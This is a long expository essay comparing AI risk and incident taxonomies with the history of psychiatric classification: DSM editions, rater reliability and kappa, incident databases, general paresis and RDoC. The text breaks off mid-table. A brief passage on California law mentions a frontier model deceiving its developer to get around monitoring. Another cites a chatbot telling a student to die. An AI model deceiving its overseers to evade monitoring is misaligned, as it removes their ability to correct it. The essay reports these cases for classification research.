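# Building AI risk taxonomies: lessons from psychiatric classification

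## Background: psychiatric manuals and AI risk taxonomies

An AI risk taxonomy is a set of named categories for harms that AI causes or might cause, with rules for deciding which case goes where. Some taxonomies sort predicted dangers, while others sort accidents reported in the news or the answers a model gives in tests. Most are only a few years old. They overlap, and their makers often use the same word for different things.

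Psychiatrists have worked on a similar problem for much longer. The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) sorts mental disorders into categories, but the causes of most of them are unknown, and no blood test confirms depression, for example. Psychiatrists therefore based the categories mainly on what patients report and what clinicians see. They then tested whether trained people applied them the same way and published the results, including the bad ones.

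Like psychiatrists, people who classify AI risks can often see what a system did without knowing why. The comparison is limited, because an engineer can copy a model and run it a thousand times on the same input, which no psychiatrist can do with a patient.

### The DSM since 1952

Surís, Holliday and North (2016), in *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*, count five official psychiatric classifications in use in the United States by the 1950s, one each for the asylums, the Army, the Navy, the Veterans Administration and the prison association. The American Psychiatric Association published the first DSM in 1952 to unify them. It listed 106 diagnoses, and its purpose was largely administrative. In Columbia Medicine's *Columbia and the DSM*, the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum says the aim was to find out "who was in our institutions" and with which diagnoses.

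Cooper's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM)*, an entry in an encyclopedia of knowledge organization, describes that first edition as a slim, ring-bound paperback. The manual gave a short paragraph about a typical patient for each disorder, and the clinician picked the paragraph that seemed to fit best. DSM-II (1968) worked the same way. Clinicians found the format easy, as *Classification of Alcohol Use Disorders* notes, but studies from the 1960s onward showed that they often disagreed about the diagnosis. In DSM-III (1980), the Association switched to explicit criteria, which list symptoms and state how many a patient must have.

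Later editions kept that format. DSM-III-R appeared in 1987, DSM-IV in 1994, a revision of its text in 2000, and the 947-page DSM-5 in 2013. The current edition, DSM-5-TR, is a text revision from March 2022. Psychiatrists still disagree about what belongs in the manual. *Should Postpartum Psychosis Be Included in the DSM?* (Mirhom, 2026) argues for a separate entry for postpartum psychosis, which clinicians now have to record as a variant of other disorders. *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (American Psychiatric Association, 2026) outlines a proposal by one of the Association's committees, made in January 2026, to redesign the whole manual.

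The World Health Organization publishes its own manual, the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD), whose chapter on mental disorders closely resembles the DSM. But the DSM is unusually influential in the United States. Insurers routinely require a DSM diagnosis before they pay for treatment, Cooper writes, and schools and courts also rely on its categories. A badly defined category can therefore harm people outside clinics too.

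### Kinds of AI risk taxonomy

AI risk classification in 2026 looks a little like American psychiatric classification before 1952. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched for general frameworks of AI risk and extracted the categories from each to build *The AI Risk Repository*. By the time the journal *Patterns* published the work in March 2026, they had 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, and all but five of the frameworks had appeared after 2020. The team eventually settled on 24 subdomains of risk. The average framework included risks from 8 of them, the narrowest from one and the broadest from 20. The frameworks also used the same words for different risks. "Privacy" can refer to protection from a model leaking personal details in its training data, or to freedom from government surveillance. A filter that stops the leak does nothing about the surveillance.

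The product of that search, the MIT AI Risk Repository, is a public database of *possible* risks, classified under two taxonomies. The Causal Taxonomy classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system caused them, whether they were caused on purpose, and whether they were caused before or after deployment. The Domain Taxonomy groups risks by their effects into seven broad domains, which are divided into the 24 subdomains. The living version, on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, links every entry to its source document. Each entry is a category or subcategory as its original author worded it, so the same danger can appear under several names, and the figure of 1,725 is better read as a count of descriptions than of separate dangers.

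Unlike lists of possible risks, incident taxonomies need actual events to classify. The main collection is the AI Incident Database, a Responsible AI Collaborative project that gathers reports of AI systems causing harm or nearly doing so. VCU's *The AI Incident Database* (2025) reported a total of more than 1,200 incidents in November 2025, including deepfake investment scams and autopilot collisions. The numbering on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* has since reached 1697.

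Incident 1697 itself shows how much depends on the choice of labels. A former police officer in California reportedly used a license-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* offers three sets of labels for such a case:

- With the harm taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group, a rater would record what kind of harm occurred and in which sector.
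- With a set called Goals, Methods, and Failures, the rater would look for a technical failure. There may have been none, since the plate reader apparently worked as its makers intended.
- With the labels from the MIT Repository, the rater would presumably write down a human cause, intentional, after deployment.

All of these are reasonable descriptions of one event, and a statistician who counted "AI failures" would get a different total from each.

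A fourth scheme, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, draws on the same incidents. It has 13 types of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic, and a language model assigns the ratings from the reports. The *Harm Taxonomy* notes that rating single events misses harm that builds up across many of them, such as the displacement of workers. The Repository can list risks without a specific event, which lets it include a subdomain on inequality and declining job quality.

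People who test models before release use hazard lists, which name kinds of output that a model should refuse to produce or should handle with care, such as instructions for making a weapon. Testers write prompts for each hazard, run the model on them, and have people or another model mark each response as acceptable or not. Each rating covers a single response, which the rater has in full.

Finally, legislators sort AI systems to assign legal duties. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. For chatbots, it mainly requires that people be told they are talking to an AI. These tiers depend largely on what a system is for, so a system can be classed as high-risk without ever having hurt anyone. The MIT initiative's incident tracker also applies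 the Act's risk levels to past incidents.

Raters in these settings look at very different material: a sentence in a paper, a few news stories of uneven quality, a complete model response, or the stated purpose of a product. Good agreement between raters in one setting is therefore weak evidence of good agreement in another.

### Symptoms and causes

Fever is a symptom-based category, defined by what people can observe. Anyone with a thermometer can identify it, and it includes patients with influenza, an infected wound or malaria. Malaria is a cause-based category, defined by infection with a particular kind of parasite. Confirming it requires a blood test. The difference matters for treatment because paracetamol will bring down most fevers but will not kill the parasite.

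The same distinction applies to AI. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a drug is safe at ten times its real maximum dose. A rater needs only the answer and a reliable reference book to classify this as "false output", a symptom-based category. The case would probably go under "False or misleading information" in the Repository's Domain Taxonomy. Suppose engineers then trace the mistake to a batch of training documents in which a faulty script had dropped the decimal points. They could classify it as "corrupted training data", a cause-based category. Knowing the cause, they can see what to repair and that other doses from the same batch of documents may be wrong.

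However, the rater could not have identified that cause from the answer. The same wrong dose might have come from a model that guessed because its training rewarded confident answers, or from an inaccurate web page that the model had just looked up. A person's intent also counts as a cause and can be just as hard to identify, because a false claim that a scammer told a model to write may be identical to one that a model made by mistake.

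Doctors have good reason to want to know the cause of an illness. Surís and colleagues give the example of pneumonia, heart failure, lung cancer and blood clots in the lung, which affect the same part of the body and share some symptoms but need different treatments. They also warn against assuming a cause without testing it, which a label based only on symptoms at least avoids, because the assumption may be wrong and lead to the wrong treatment.

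In practice, most classifications mix the two. Cooper points out that DSM-5 groups psychotic disorders by their symptoms, including psychosis caused by drugs or medical illness, but groups trauma- and stressor-related disorders by cause. The Repository's Domain Taxonomy is also mixed. It classifies risks by effect, but its definition of "Unequal performance across groups" names biased training data as a source of the problem. A rater who finds unequal performance but knows nothing about the training data has to decide whether a case must involve biased data to fit the category.

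### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which independent raters give the same case the same label. Validity is the extent to which a category picks out something real or useful beyond the raters' agreement. People easily confuse the two because a category that everyone applies the same way seems valid.

A category can be reliable without being valid. Two raters with an incident database and a calendar would agree on practically every case of "AI incidents first reported on a Tuesday", but the category has no validity for any purpose a safety team might have. Engineers can't learn from it what went wrong, regulators can't learn what to prevent, and there is no reason to expect the next Tuesday incident to resemble the last.

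A sensible-sounding label such as "chatbot error" might be easy to apply consistently but still group together errors that need different repairs. It would cover errors caused by corrupted training data, by the model guessing confidently, and by a bad web page.

Poor reliability is a problem even when a category corresponds to something real. If raters cannot agree on which cases belong to the category, any count of those cases depends on who did the counting. Surís and colleagues cite an old warning that valid criteria are of little use to clinicians who cannot apply them consistently.

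The makers of DSM-III prioritized reliability. According to *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms*, they knew that validity mattered but had too little information to test it, and they hoped it would follow once researchers could identify similar groups of patients. How far it did is disputed. *Towards a genuinely medical model for psychiatric nosology* quotes the first page of a leading textbook, according to which there is "little reason to believe that these categories are valid". That is one textbook's judgment of a whole manual, and some diagnoses have much better support than others. Still, it is a reason to test a classification's validity even when its agreement scores are good.

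### Measuring agreement with kappa

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of cases on which two raters agree. It flatters them, because some agreement happens by luck. Two people who answer yes or no by tossing coins will agree about half the time without having looked at anything. Kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

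The numerator is the raters' agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the most agreement beyond chance they could have reached. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose two raters read the same 100 incident reports and judge whether the system in each report caused physical harm. Each rater says yes to 50 reports and no to 50, and they agree on 90.

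| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: yes** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **Rater A: no** | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Observed agreement is 90 out of 100, or 0.90. For chance agreement, imagine that both raters keep their habit of saying yes half the time but hand out the answers blindly. They would both say yes on 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 of the reports and both say no on another 0.25, so chance agreement is 0.50. Then

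kappa = (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80

The raters would have disagreed on 50 reports by chance alone. They disagreed on 10, which is 80% fewer. The formula does not measure validity, so raters would score close to 1 even on the Tuesday category.

Chance agreement depends on how many categories the raters have and how they spread their answers among them, so the same raw agreement can be poor in one study and respectable in another. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, had 1,038 doctors in 19 countries diagnose written cases, with a list of 30 disorders to choose from. Any two doctors agreed about 55% of the time. On the yes-or-no question above, 55% would give a kappa of 0.10, hardly better than the coins. But with answers scattered over so many diagnoses, chance agreement was only about 13%, and the doctors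 scored 0.48. (The study used Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows for many raters and runs on the same scale.)

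## Deciding what to classify and for whom

Raters cannot agree on a label until someone has decided what counts as a case. That decision depends on who will use the labels, because an engineer and a regulator looking at the same accident want to know different things. Taxonomy developers should settle both questions before writing definitions.

### One manual, many users

The DSM grew out of statistical manuals that US psychiatric institutions used to record their patients' diagnoses (Rix, 2026, *Is justice served by reliance on ICD and DSM classifications*). *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the main purpose of diagnostic classification* (Vrigkou, Stamatakis and Umla-Runge, 2023) pooled eight studies that asked a total of 9,276 mental health professionals about the main purpose of diagnostic manuals. About 44% chose communication between clinicians, 20% chose treatment decisions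 and only 4% chose national statistics. The review also covered three studies of how useful professionals find the manuals. Professionals rated them least useful for treatment decisions, while administrative requirements scored among the highest in two of the three studies, so clinicians apparently get less help with treatment than they want.

Courts use the manuals too. Rix quotes a colleague's estimate that their use in legal proceedings was rare in the 1980s but has been "almost obligatory" since about 2005. DSM-5 warns that the Association wrote its definition of mental disorder for clinicians, public health workers and researchers, and not for all the technical needs of courts.

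In one of Rix's cases, doctors wanted to treat a detained patient, Mr B, without his consent. An expert instructed by his solicitors objected that Mr B had never met the criteria for hypomania, which require at least four days of symptoms, or for mania, which require at least seven. The court called four days an arbitrary minimum and refused to let the criteria decide the legal question. A fixed minimum helps researchers in different hospitals study similar patients, but the court had to decide whether doctors could lawfully treat Mr B.

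Insurers' needs can conflict with clinicians' in a similar way. An insurer wants a yes-or-no diagnosis before paying. But research that Rix cites suggests that people just below the threshold for depression may be as unwell as people just above it, so a clinician may have good reason to treat someone whom the manual excludes. Researchers looking for causes have also objected to DSM diagnoses. The director of the US National Institute of Mental Health complained that the diagnoses rest on agreement about clusters of symptoms, not on laboratory measures, and the institute turned away from DSM-5 as a basis for the research it funds.

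### Valid categories and useful ones

The background section used "validity" for categories that pick out something real or useful. *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (Kendell and Jablensky, 2003) separates the real from the useful. On its account, a category based on symptoms is valid only if a "zone of rarity" surrounds it, meaning that few people have a condition halfway between it and its neighbours or between it and normal health. A category based on something more fundamental, such as a gene, needs a clear difference at that level. Down's syndrome qualifies because nearly everyone either has the extra chromosome 21 or does not. According to research that Rix cites, no clear gap separates major depression from generalised anxiety disorder, so neither qualifies.

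Most attempts to find zones of rarity between mental disorders had failed by 2003, although Kendell and Jablensky add that researchers had mostly not done the right kind of study. They conclude that few psychiatric diagnoses were known to be valid but many were extremely useful. A diagnosis is useful if it helps a clinician predict the outcome or the response to treatment, or gives researchers something to test.

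Usefulness comes in degrees and depends on the user. Schizophrenia may be an invaluable concept to a psychiatrist, they write, and of little use to a criminal lawyer or a geneticist studying psychosis. A single diagnosis can also need different definitions for different purposes. The DSM-IV definition of schizophrenia predicts outcomes well, largely because it requires the illness to have lasted some time. A broader definition that includes related conditions is better for identifying a syndrome that runs in families.

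Not everyone accepts such a strict meaning of "valid". Robert Spitzer, the principal architect of DSM-III, treated validity and clinical utility as more or less the same thing. Kendell and Jablensky also concede that other branches of medicine do not use their test, and that high blood pressure shades into normal blood pressure. Doctors still treat high blood pressure, so the lack of a natural boundary is a weak reason to drop a category. But Kendell and Jablensky are right that anyone who calls a category useful should say who is using it, in what circumstances and for what purpose.

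The "high-risk" tier in the EU AI Act has no natural boundary, since legislators chose where to draw the line. A company can still use the tier to find out which duties it has, but the tier is nearly useless to an engineer trying to find out why a hiring tool rejects good applicants.

Kendell and Jablensky also warn that once a diagnosis has a name, people tend to treat it as a thing that explains the symptoms. The same can happen with AI. Someone who says that a chatbot gave a wrong drug dose "because it hallucinated" has renamed the error without explaining it.

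### What counts as a case

People who classify AI risks have to decide what counts as one case. Psychiatrists rarely do, because each patient is a separate person. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in November 2024 in which Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. A rater could classify that event in at least five ways.

| Unit | What the rater looks at | Likely category |
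|---|---|---|
| Possible risk | A danger that someone described in advance | Exposure to toxic content |
| Incident | What happened to this student | Incident if the student came to harm, otherwise hazard |
| Harm | The effect on the student | Psychological harm to one person |
| Model behaviour | The chatbot's reply | Abuse, or encouragement of suicide |
| Whole system | Gemini as a product | General-purpose chatbot |

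If the student had laughed it off, there would be no harm to classify, but the reply would be just as bad and a tester would still want it fixed. If the same words had reached someone in crisis who then died, the harm would be far worse, but the model behaviour would be the same. The classification of the whole system would also be the same in each case. For example, *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes an OECD framework that classifies systems on five dimensions, including the economic context, the input data and the task, and a rater could fill in all five without knowing what happened to the student.

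The table's distinction between incidents and hazards comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that sets widely used policy standards. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health (including mental health), critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, so near misses count as hazards.

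Editors of the AI Incident Database, unlike the OECD, count near misses as incidents. If a driverless car stops just short of a pedestrian, that would be an incident in their database and a hazard for the OECD. A researcher who added the two collections together would be mixing crashes with near-crashes. When Allmendinger and colleagues combined three databases, they avoided this by checking each record from the OECD's monitor for actual harm. They ended up with 9,001 incidents since 2016.

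Legislators also disagree about the unit. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the definitions in several laws. A "serious incident" under the EU AI Act requires harm, such as a death. In California, a developer must also report a frontier model that deceives the developer to get around its monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. This clause covers a model behaviour and doesn't require harm, so the same deception could be reportable in California but not in the EU.

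Even people who agree on the definition of an incident can count differently. If a chatbot gives 10,000 people the same wrong dose, they might count one incident or 10,000. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem. The AI Incident Database treats an ongoing episode, together with any later lawsuits, as one incident. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) notes that the database has a separate label, "variant", for similar events involving the same systems. Counting one incident makes sense for an engineer who has one fault to repair, but a public health official would want to know about all 10,000 people.

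The definition of "risk" is even less settled than that of "incident". Slattery and colleagues found that only 8 of the 65 documents in the 2025 version of their review explicitly defined it. Six of those definitions combine how likely something is with how bad it would be. The other two define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives and as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The review team used a broader definition, the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence associated with developing or deploying AI.

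The Repository does not record how likely or severe its entries are, so by the most common definition of risk, they only describe what might go wrong, and someone still has to estimate the risk. Slattery and colleagues also acknowledge that the database does not distinguish steps on the way to harm, such as a poorly trained model, from the harm itself. A rater who counted both could count the same danger twice.

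### Matching categories to users

A database editor who wants to track trends needs categories that stay the same from year to year and a rule for what counts as one case. The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) sets out what its editors look for in a new taxonomy: categories that fit the incidents already in the database, definitions clear enough to settle disputes, a manageable number of labels, and labels that do not blame anyone.

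That last preference would not suit regulators, because they have to decide who is responsible. The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider of a system from the deployer who uses it, and gives them different duties. Regulators also need to know how severe the harm was. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the Act gives a company ten days to report a death but only two to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

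People who test models worry more about gaps in coverage than about blame. A list of hazards shows them which ones have no test prompts yet, and some overlap between hazards does little harm beyond adding a few redundant tests. They also need a rule for when a response counts as a failure, but Slattery and colleagues say their framework does not offer criteria for deciding when a system poses a risk. An engineer trying to fix a failure needs to know its cause, which neither a count used to track trends nor a failed test necessarily reveals.

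Allmendinger and colleagues provide some evidence of how much is left out when a record is designed around one kind of user. Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. For 1,901 AI incidents, the researchers checked whether the companies involved had disclosed that type of risk in their filings before the incident. Language models did most of the labelling, and people checked samples. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, and for 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes.

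In one of the missing cases, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The outlets could lose their income without Google's shareholders noticing much.

The result does not depend heavily on how finely the researchers divided the risks. Even when they counted the disclosure of any AI harm as a match, 26% of incidents had no match. Company filings are not taxonomies, and lawyers may have reasons to leave risks out, but a list of AI risks built from these filings would miss most of the harm to people outside the company.

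One response is to make a single form that covers everyone's needs. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* has 29 criteria, intended to help policymakers with tasks ranging from identifying high-risk systems to evaluating AI's impact on people and the planet. Another is to keep a separate taxonomy for each question. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) labels more than 1,000 governance documents separately by risk, actor, industry sector and stage of development, among other things.

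Sidhu and colleagues favour several taxonomies for incidents because each can answer a different question, although they think conflicting legal definitions must eventually be reconciled. Applying several taxonomies takes a lot of work, however, and nobody has applied any of the AI Incident Database's taxonomies to the whole database. A small team would probably do better to choose one main user and label every case for that user than to label a fraction of the cases for everyone.

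### How far the comparison with psychiatry goes

Kendell and Jablensky compare psychiatry to most of medicine 200 years ago, when doctors had to define diseases by their symptoms. Someone classifying a chatbot's failure from a news report is in a similar position.

The engineers who built a chatbot can rerun it, change its training and look inside it, so they can test possible causes by experiment. Many people who classify AI incidents have no such access. They may have only a few news stories, which is less information than a psychiatrist gets from talking to a patient for an hour.

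AI systems also change much faster than mental disorders seem to. Kendell and Jablensky point out that a diagnosis becomes more useful as researchers study it, and psychiatrists have been studying schizophrenia since the 19th century. A company may replace a model before anyone has finished studying its failures. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy that was based on technical methods and designed before the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Raters using it now would have to put most incidents under "other". Categories based on harm should last longer, because a death from wrong medical advice is the same harm whatever kind of model gave it.

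Another difference is that people who classify AI risks must include harms that have never happened, whereas psychiatrists describe only disorders that patients have had. Waiting for the first catastrophe would defeat the purpose of classifying AI risks. Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents to 22 of the Repository's 24 subdomains, but this does not show that most AI risks have already happened, because the subdomains are broad. One covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm together, so a minor cyberattack would be enough to match it. For dangers without precedent, raters can only practise on invented cases, and good agreement on those may not carry over to real ones.

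The comparison with psychiatry is weakest for risks that come from institutions. The Repository has a subdomain for competition between AI developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems, and another for inadequate regulation. Researchers can't study these risks by interviewing a patient or rerunning a model, because the danger comes from how companies and governments respond to each other, and each may be acting sensibly from its own point of view. Anyone classifying these risks would probably learn more from economists who study banking crises than from psychiatrists.

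## Symptoms or causes: what psychiatry chose and what followed

In DSM-III (1980), the American Psychiatric Association defined most disorders by their symptoms and left out theories about causes. One of the association's committees now wants to include causes again.

### Why DSM-III left causes out

American psychiatrists in the 1970s belonged to rival schools. Psychoanalysts traced many symptoms to unconscious conflicts, behaviourists thought patients had learned them, and biological psychiatrists looked for faults in the brain. None of them had enough evidence to convince the others. In Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026), the psychiatrist Awais Aftab quotes the American Psychiatric Association's current planning committee, which recalls "several conflicting hypotheses" and "limited empirical data".

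A mistaken theory could also harm patients. Between the 1940s and the 1970s, many psychiatrists considered schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder untreatable. *Reframing “Treatment-Resistant” as “Difficult-To-Treat”* (Miller, 2026) largely attributes this view to psychoanalytic assumptions about the kind of relationship a patient had to form with the analyst before treatment could work.

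DSM-III used phobias to explain its approach. A psychoanalyst might think that a man's terror of spiders is really anxiety about something else, while a behaviourist might think that he learned it from a bad experience. Both can see that he is terrified of spiders and avoids them, so both can diagnose a phobia. DSM-II had made this harder by putting phobias among the "neuroses", which it described partly in terms of anxiety that patients controlled unconsciously. DSM-III broke up that group but, after psychoanalysts protested, kept the word "neurosis" in brackets after some of the new names.

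The manual was never completely neutral about causes. Real Psychiatry's *DSM-6?* (2026), a psychiatrist's blog post, cites one DSM table that lists 127 diagnoses involving specific substances. A clinician who diagnoses alcohol withdrawal names a cause that psychoanalysts and behaviourists have no reason to dispute. The editors left causes out mainly where psychiatrists disagreed about them.

The philosopher Carl Hempel had already given psychiatrists a reason to treat description as a first step. In a 1961 paper, based on a talk he gave them two years earlier, he said that a science tends to begin by describing things and finding simple regularities. Its theories come later, and its categories change to fit them. Biologists, for example, first grouped species by form and later by ancestry. Doctors had similarly moved from classifying diseases by symptoms towards classifying by causes.

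Hempel's advice supports starting with symptoms but doesn't specify when to move on to causes. Amador Rivera complains in *Notes from a South American Psychiatrist on the Future DSM* that psychiatrists never did. On this account, DSM-III's neutrality about causes began as an emergency response to the poor reliability of diagnoses in the 1970s and became permanent.

### General paresis

The best argument for cause-based categories in psychiatry is general paresis, also called general paralysis of the insane. Patients could become manic or depressed, slur their speech, have trouble walking and lose their mental abilities. *Malaria therapy for neurosyphilis at Mont Park Hospital for the insane* (Clayton, 2025) reports that the disease accounted for up to a fifth of the men admitted to asylums around 1900. About 80% of untreated patients died within four years of becoming ill.

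In 1822 the French doctor Antoine Bayle showed that patients with general paresis had inflammation in the brain and the membranes around it. *The past, present and future of Alzheimer's disease* (Nitrini, 2023) reports that it took more than 90 years to prove what caused the inflammation. Doctors were still guessing in 1901, when *Progress in Psychiatry* listed a mixture of syphilis, alcohol, heredity and sexual excess as the cause and described the typical patient as having an "ardent temperament".

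Some of the guesses came with what looked like good evidence. Bullen (1907), in *Psychiatry*, reviews Ford Robertson and McRae's theory that the cause was a bacterium resembling the one that causes diphtheria. They made a serum against the bacterium and reported that all 12 patients they treated themselves had improved. So had 6 of 9 patients treated by other doctors, although another 13 were unaccounted for. But Candler tested the blood of 24 patients on 41 occasions and never found the bacterium, and others had found similar bacteria in many sane people.

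Bullen still thought the serum results were hopeful. If a committee in 1907 had insisted on defining general paresis by its cause, it might have chosen the wrong bacterium, and the choice would have looked right because some patients seemed to improve.

In 1913 Hideyo Noguchi and J. W. Moore found the bacterium that causes syphilis in the brains of patients with general paresis. *The Passing of Parasyphilis* (1914), a short medical notice, gives Noguchi's count as 48 brains out of 200, but the bacteria were sparse and hard to find. The writer expected better techniques to reveal them in every case.

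Doctors had known for decades that general paresis occurred almost exclusively in people who had had syphilis. But because the usual treatments for syphilis did not help, they had called it "parasyphilitic", meaning that it followed syphilis without being a form of it. The failure of these treatments had misled doctors about the cause, just as the apparent success of the serum had.

Once doctors knew the cause, they knew what a treatment had to kill. Miller notes that penicillin, which had replaced earlier treatments by the 1950s, turned a fatal illness into an infection that doctors could treat or prevent. They could not have known to try it from the symptoms alone. But Noguchi could examine 200 brains from patients with the same disease only because earlier doctors had grouped those patients by symptoms, which is roughly the order of events Hempel described.

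### What happened when the category changed

Switching to a cause-based category can also make a treatment look better than it is. Clayton examined the records of Reginald Ellery, a psychiatrist in Melbourne who gave patients malaria in the 1920s because the fever was supposed to treat general paresis. The treatment's inventor won a Nobel Prize in 1927.

Ellery's early articles were about "general paralysis". By 1928 he was writing about "neurosyphilis", which covers any syphilis of the nervous system, including forms that patients were more likely to recover from. He reported that 42% of his 90 patients had gone home, and compared his results with a remission rate of 4% in untreated general paresis.

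The hospital's records show how much the mix of patients mattered. Among voluntary patients, 41% had a diagnosis of general paresis, and 86% went home before July 1929. Among involuntary patients, 84% had that diagnosis and only 22% went home. Voluntary patients were probably also richer and healthier to begin with, so the diagnosis doesn't explain the whole difference. But Ellery was comparing a broad new category with a narrow old one that contained the sickest patients.

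Ellery also depended on an unreliable blood test. In 1929, 24% of patients admitted to the state's mental hospitals tested positive for syphilis, which even he thought was too high. He introduced a more accurate version of the test, and the figure for 1930 was 15.6%. Some of the people he had infected with malaria may never have had syphilis.

### Disorders with many causes

General paresis strongly influenced what psychiatrists expected to find in other disorders. In *From Many to One to Many*, the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler writes that finding a single cause became a way to prove that a disorder was legitimate. But when psychiatrists examined the brains of patients with schizophrenia, they found nothing consistently wrong, as Kendler recounts in VCU Magazine's *Ken Kendler*.

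*Causation and Causal Explanation in Psychiatry* (Kalis, Strijbos and colleagues, 2017) concludes that almost all mental disorders seem to have many causes, including genes, brain function, psychology and social conditions. These causes also interact. For instance, a gene might matter only in people who had a violent childhood, so a researcher who studied the gene alone could miss its effect. *Permissive and instructive causality* makes the general point that studying the parts of such a system separately can't fully explain how the whole behaves.

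General paresis occurred only in people with syphilis, so doctors could define it by that cause, even though most people with syphilis never developed it. Schizophrenia has no known cause that is present in every case.

Genetic risk scores show the difficulty. These scores add up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants, and Aftab reports that people in the top 10% for schizophrenia have 2.3 times the usual odds of the diagnosis. If about 1 person in 100 develops schizophrenia, only about 2 in 100 of the people with high scores would have it, and roughly four-fifths of all people with schizophrenia would have scores outside the top 10%. A committee that defined schizophrenia by a high score would therefore diagnose mostly healthy people and miss most patients.

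### The Research Domain Criteria

In 2009 the US National Institute of Mental Health began a project called the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), which organises research around functions of the brain and behaviour. Its framework is a grid. The rows are functions in six broad domains:

- responses to threat and loss
- responses to reward
- cognition, such as attention and memory
- social processes
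- arousal and sleep
- movement

The columns are ways of studying each function, from genes and cells through brain circuits to behaviour and what people report about themselves.

Suppose a researcher wants to study fear. In a conventional study, she might compare 100 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) to 100 healthy people. She would leave out someone with panic disorder, even if that person reacted to threats exactly as the PTSD patients did. In an RDoC study, she could recruit people with many diagnoses or none, measure how strongly each reacts to a threat, and look for differences in their brains that correlate with the reaction.

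The institute wanted RDoC to replace DSM diagnoses as the starting point for research. Clinicians would keep using the DSM, at least until researchers found something better.

Researchers have found some candidates with this general approach. One consortium gave people with psychosis several tests, including brain scans, eye tracking and recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The results suggested three biological types, which cut across the usual diagnoses. According to Aftab, patients with low electrical activity may respond better to the drug clozapine, but researchers still need to confirm this.

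Clinicians have not adopted RDoC as a replacement for the DSM. *Beyond DSM Categories* (2026) credits it with a lot of new science, but attributes its limited use partly to clinicians' conservatism and partly to the difference between understanding a brain function and having a set of diseases to diagnose. RDoC was designed for research, so this is only a mild criticism, but 17 years of studying functions have not yet produced a manual that a clinician could use.

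Critics also warn that the same abnormality in the brain can have different causes. People with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and people with psychosis may have similar problems in the frontal lobe. Stimulants help with ADHD but can make psychosis worse. A doctor who relied on a brain measurement and ignored the symptoms could give a patient the wrong drug.

### The axes of DSM-III

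The editors of DSM-III did not ignore the patient's circumstances. They asked clinicians to assess each patient on five separate axes:

| Axis | What the clinician recorded |
|---|---|
| I | Most mental disorders |
| II | Personality disorders and some developmental disorders |
| III | Physical illnesses |
| IV | How severe the patient's recent stresses were |
| V | How well the patient had been functioning |

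Suppose a man with diabetes became depressed after losing his job. The clinician would record the depression on Axis I, the diabetes on Axis III, the stress of losing his job on Axis IV and how well he had been coping on Axis V. The clinician could record that losing the job had contributed to the depression, but the definition of depression stayed the same for everyone.

The Association dropped the axes in DSM-5 (2013). It said in the introduction that the division between the first three axes had never implied a fundamental difference between the conditions on them. Clinicians could therefore put all those conditions in one list, with separate notes on stresses and disability.

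It also abandoned the 100-point scale that clinicians used for Axis V, partly because the scale mixed symptoms with functioning. Someone reading a score between 41 and 50 couldn't tell whether the patient had serious symptoms, such as suicidal thoughts, or was functioning badly and couldn't keep a job.

DSM-5 recommended a World Health Organization questionnaire about disability as a substitute, but put it in a section for measures that needed more study. According to Aftab, the new committee thinks this wrongly suggested that the questionnaire was not ready for routine use. The book's structure led to the neglect of functioning, although the committee's chair, Maria Oquendo, says in the American Psychiatric Association's podcast episode *The Future of the DSM* that the Association had not intended this.

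### The 2026 proposal

The committee's plan would restore much of what the axes recorded. In *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM*, Oquendo and colleagues (2026) also consider ending the manual's neutrality about causes and treating biology, environment and the interaction between them as "key determinants of mental disorders".

A clinician would record information in four domains. The committee illustrates them with a patient who has three diagnoses:

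| Domain | What it covers | The example patient |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Social circumstances, development, other illnesses, functioning and quality of life | Low income, threat of losing a job, physical abuse in childhood, irritable bowel syndrome |
| Biology | Measurements such as brain scans, genetic tests and blood tests | An overactive amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear |
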